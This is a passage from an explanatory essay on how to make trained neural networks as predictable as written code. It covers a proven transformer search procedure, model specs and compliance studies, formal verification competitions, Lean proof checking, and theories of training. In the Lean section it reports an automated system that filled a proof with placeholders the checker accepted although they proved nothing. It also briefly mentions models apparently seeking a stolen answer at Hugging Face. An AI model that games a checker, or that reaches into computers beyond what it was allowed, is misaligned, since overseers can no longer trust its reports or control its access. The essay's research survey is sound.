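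They suggest that pretraining may give models little reason to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during pretraining, it still continues from the correct "an" in the text. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning could help more. The openly available models in these studies are all far smaller than frontier models. Among the Qwen models, the ability to plan grew with size, so today's best models may plan further ahead.

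### A search with a proof

Researchers have to work out after training whether a network contains a search. Ma and Sojoudi instead chose a search, set a network's weights to carry it out, and proved that the network works. They also produced computer-checked versions of their proofs.

Their transformer reads a list of one-way links between points, along with a start and a target, and writes down its route as it goes. With k layers, it can see whether the target is within L = 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. At each point it applies these rules in order:

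- If the target is within L steps through one or more unvisited neighbours, move to the first of them.
- Otherwise, move to the first unvisited neighbour.
- If there are no unvisited neighbours, go back to the previous point on the route.

The network checks only whether the target is in range, not how far away it is. If the target is four steps beyond one neighbour and one step beyond another, the network takes whichever neighbour comes first in its fixed order, so it can miss the shortest route.

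A transformer with 15 layers, as many as Leela's network has, could look 4,097 steps ahead by this method, while Cruz found only weak signs of a seventh move in Leela. The comparison is loose, because the method needs a list of every link and nobody could list all the positions in chess. Still, it suggests that the short look-ahead in trained networks isn't due to the number of layers.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can find suitable weights for the simplest version, which has two layers and no extra look-ahead. They did not prove whether training would find the deeper versions. In the two-layer version, one attention head in the second layer favours unvisited neighbours and another the way back. The researchers set the first layer by hand, and training adjusted how strongly each of these heads responded. Every training example used the same small graph with its points relabelled. In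 a simulation with 16 points, the trained heads eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations, drawn from 300 random graphs.

The network is clearly searching, since it tries alternatives and backs out of dead ends, but the search doesn't involve a stored goal. The target comes from the prompt, and a user can change it by typing a different one. Most of the search happens in the route the network writes out, not inside its layers. Large trained models seem to search more approximately, guided by heuristics, and the proof doesn't cover that.

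## What would make a trained network as predictable as written code?

Developers of large models start with a network whose procedure nobody chose, so they can't do what Ma and Sojoudi did. To make the network predictable, they can instead state more fully what they want, prove things about the finished network, have a model produce code or proofs that a separate program checks, or work towards a theory of what training produces. Each remedy also tests an explanation of the surprises, since removing a cause should remove its effects.

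### Written guidelines for chatbots

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. They are the closest thing a chatbot has to a specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants without specifying how training produces it. Each policy has a level of authority. Users can override a default, such as the tone of an answer, but not a hard rule, such as the ban on helping to build bombs. OpenAI also wants the Spec to help people tell a bug from a feature.

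In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. But they generally prefer to explain Anthropic's reasons to Claude and cultivate good judgement, because rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also worry that training Claude to follow a narrow rule may change its behaviour more broadly. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the user, it might learn more generally to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs. They expect the constitution itself to be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places.

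In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in the Model Spec. They split the August 2026 version into 405 rules, each with a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple. They kept the rules in English because a formal language would blur the differences between "may", "should" and "must". Two rules of equal authority conflict if some situation meets both preconditions and no response can meet both postconditions. Since 405 rules make 81,810 pairs, the researchers grouped related rules and had a language model search each group for such situations. The model reported 13, and human reviewers confirmed five.

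In one case, a user supplies code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code in reply. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, but under another, code should normally run. In another case, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed straight into a program. One rule is to translate without comment, and another is to point out the false premise. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer guidance on false premises among the changes in that same August version.

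Five conflicts are few for a document of this size, and vague wording may be a bigger problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. Three language models judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Spec. All five models passed on 76% of a random sample of requests. On requests where their answers differed widely, all five passed only 18% of the time and all five failed 5.1% of the time, compared with 1.1% in the random sample.

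The researchers take such failures as a sign of faults in the Spec. Xie and colleagues object that models can also disagree because of differences in training or ability. The disagreement among the judges is harder to explain this way. They all had the full text of the Spec, yet any two agreed on only 68–77% of the answers. In one case, a parent asked for and received a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution. One judge found no falsehoods in it, while another thought the omission violated the accuracy requirement.

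Turning guidelines into training scores has the same difficulty. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) converts Claude's constitution into 329 items for scoring answers. One item concerns sycophancy, but when a model agrees with a user, the answer alone doesn't always show whether the agreement is flattery or the model's sincere assessment.

Models also break clear rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the model should write one. GPT-4o complied with OpenAI's Model Spec on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, but the prompts were everyday requests with no tricks, and the judge was another OpenAI model. *SpecEval*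 proposes that, at a minimum, a company's models should satisfy its own guidelines when its own models are the judges.

OpenAI says the shortfall may arise because training lags behind changes to the Spec, teaches the wrong thing by accident, or misses situations that come up only in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, as the CoinRun agent did. A perfectly written Spec would not fix any of these problems, because the model learns from examples and scores, which cover only some of the situations the text covers.

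Better guidelines should therefore remove some surprises that come from vague or conflicting aims, and they make it easier to agree that something is a fault. They can't prevent habits that training teaches by accident, like the goblins, and because they describe how a model should behave, they don't help developers predict which skills it will acquire. The cost is modest, since Xie and colleagues spent $55.62 on their search for conflicts. Anthropic worries about a more serious drawback, which is that a model that follows rules predictably may follow them when they do harm.

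### Proving that an answer can't change

Formal verification of a network proves a statement about its output for every input in a given range. Suppose a tiny network reads the brightness of two pixels, x and y, and answers "9" if its score is above zero and "4" otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, x + y − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − y)

score = h₁ − h₂

If x is 0.8 and y is 0.6, the score is h₁ − h₂ = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the answer is 9. If each pixel can vary by up to 0.03, the smallest possible h₁ is 0.34 and the largest possible h₂ is 0.26, so the score is at least 0.08. The answer is therefore 9 for every image in that range, and nobody has to test them one by one.

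If the pixels can vary by 0.08, the same method gives a minimum score of 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12, which doesn't rule out a 4. This minimum is too low because it uses the lowest x for h₁ and the highest x for h₂, and x can't be both. Within this range, x + y − 1 and x − y both stay above zero, so the score simplifies to (x + y − 1) − (x − y) = 2y − 1. Since y is at least 0.52, the score is at least 0.04, and the answer is still always 9. With a range of 0.12, y can fall to 0.48. The image with x = 0.8 and y = 0.48 scores −0.04, so the network classifies it as a 4, and the claim that the answer is always 9 is false for this range.

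The algebra was simple because neither sum crossed zero. When a sum could be positive or negative, a verification tool may have to treat the two cases separately, so 300 such neurons could produce 2^300 cases. Good tools calculate bounds tight enough to avoid most of this splitting.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report recent progress in verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One set of tasks uses networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took from seconds to days. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 claims and finding counterexamples to 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 claims about the competition's largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16 with 138 million weights.

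The type of network can make verification difficult, as can the number of weights. The competition's image-recognising transformers had at most 76,000 weights, and the team that supplied them had made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with 70 billion weights is nearly a million times as large.

A larger obstacle is deciding what to prove. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so an engineer can define a dangerous encounter by giving a range for each. No set of pixel ranges defines a pedestrian. Photographs of a person in a dark coat at dusk and a person in a yellow raincoat at noon may not share a single pixel value, and a photograph of a statue could be closer to either than they are to each other.

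Researchers therefore usually start from a particular image and prove that small changes won't alter the answer. In the competition's object-detection tasks, the network passes if at least one box it draws still identifies the same object after any small change to the pixels. Another set of tasks covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof would be useful against someone who tampers with an image, but it doesn't show that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a new image.

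A second network can define the images that a proof covers. Ladner and colleagues describe tasks in which an image generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and another network estimates the distance from the picture. A tool can then try to prove that the estimate is close to the chosen distance for a range of generated pictures. But the proof covers only what the generator can draw, and the generator is itself a learned program that may draw some vehicles badly.

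Many networks also fail the narrower test. In 36 of 45 tasks with road-sign recognisers, α,β-CROWN found a small change that altered the answer, and no tool proved any of the other nine safe. Special training can make networks easier to verify, but it also makes them less accurate. One network that classifies small photographs was right on 83.5% of test images, and on 66.0% the tool could also prove that changing each colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255 wouldn't alter the answer. For a version trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

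A successful proof rules out every surprise of the stated kind within the stated range. If the claim is precise and the network is small enough, a tool can prove or disprove it without anyone reading the weights. This suggests that unreadable weights alone don't make a program unpredictable. For detecting pedestrians, nobody has a precise claim for the tool to check.

### A search with a separate checker

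A language model wrote most of Vibecheck, the verification tool that came second in the competition. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8, and it gave no incorrect results. Anyone can check a counterexample it reports by running the network on that input, but users have to trust the tool when it reports a proof. Some of the other tools gave wrong answers, including one from α,β-CROWN, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

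Mathematicians already have programs that check proofs. Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if each step follows from its rules, whether a person or a model found the steps. This guarantee holds even if nobody understands how a model searched for the proof, because Lean checks only the proof the model returns.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a May 2026 proof that shows what the arrangement can and can't do. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast this number can grow with n. A general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of points that exceed the limit, using methods from a distant branch of number theory. Nine mathematicians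 checked the proof and published an explanation the same day.

Translating the disproof into Lean was harder. One team gave the job to an automated system, but Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory. The system used placeholders instead, which Lean accepted even though they proved nothing. This can happen because a checker takes definitions as given. If someone defines a "good" arrangement so loosely that every arrangement is good, Lean will accept a proof that good arrangements exist, just as an empty list can satisfy a careless specification for sorting.

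Another team completed a computer-checked proof by listing the two deepest results from number theory as assumptions. The Lean proof therefore shows that the conjecture is false if those two results hold. They come from a long-established body of mathematics, so there is little reason to doubt the conclusion, but a reader has to look at the theorem's statement to find the assumptions.

The method surprised mathematicians, and checking it did not make it less surprising. But the surprise is harmless because the result is correct, as with AlphaDev's missing instruction.

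An accepted proof is guaranteed to be correct, but it doesn't show how the model will behave on its next task or what it did while looking for the proof. A checker would still accept a correct answer stolen from another company's computers, which is apparently what OpenAI's models were after at Hugging Face. This method also can't help with requests that have no formal statement, such as "comfort my friend".

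For tasks that can be stated formally, the main burden is the human work of writing the statement, building the library of definitions it relies on, and making sure that both mean what they should. Park wants AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that a machine can check, but accepts that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer a badly specified question.

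### Could there be a physics of training?

A good theory of deep learning might let researchers predict what a network will learn without reading all of its weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that one is beginning to emerge. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They point out that researchers can record every weight and every step of training, and conclude that the main challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

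Part of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. The smallest example has one input and two weights, u and v, which multiply it in turn, so the output is uvx. Suppose it should learn to return its input unchanged, which requires uv = 1. If the loss is ½(1 − uv)² and both weights start at the same small positive value, gradient descent with very small steps makes the product p = uv grow as

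p(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/p₀ − 1)e^(−2t))

where p₀ is the starting product and t is the training time. If p₀ is one millionth, p stays below 0.1 until t is about 5.8, then climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in the next 2.2. Somebody watching the output would see almost nothing happen and then a sudden improvement, and the formula predicts when it will come.

Simon and colleagues cite four other kinds of evidence. Very wide or very deep networks can be simpler to analyse than ordinary ones, much as a gas with very many molecules has a well-defined temperature. Simple empirical laws, including the scaling laws for the loss, hold across many models. Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings, such as the learning rate, from the rest of the process. Finally, different networks have similar internal representations, which Furman also cites as evidence.

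Park doubts that this amounts to a theory yet. Researchers have fragments, but Park writes that there is still no systematic account of how large networks form concepts, why some abilities appear abruptly, or which kinds of reasoning will emerge at a given size. Park's example is the modular-addition network, which people could decode only because they recognised the trigonometry in it. Frontier models are many orders of magnitude larger and may contain mathematics that nobody would recognise.

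The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Simon and colleagues call current understanding "primitive" and say theory plays little part in everyday practice. Park doesn't claim a theory is impossible and wants more mathematicians to work on one. They differ mainly over how much the existing fragments of theory are worth. The two-weight formula explains one abrupt improvement, but in a network with a single skill to learn. Park complains that nobody can give such an explanation for a language model, and Simon and colleagues don't offer a counterexample.

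Even if it succeeds, learning mechanics may not provide the kind of prediction that a programmer gets from code. Simon and colleagues prioritize accurate predictions of averages and other broad statistics over worst-case guarantees. Such a theory might have predicted how widely the fifty copies of ResNet-50 would vary on pixelated photographs, but probably not which copy would fail on which photograph. Developers could use the theory to choose safer training methods and decide when to look for new abilities, but they would still have to test the particular network they planned to release.

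Making a trained network as predictable as written code would take years of research with no certain result, and Park fears that the United States is losing the people who could do the work. Harvard has cut its intake of doctoral students in mathematics by more than half, and George Washington University admitted no new funded ones in 2026.
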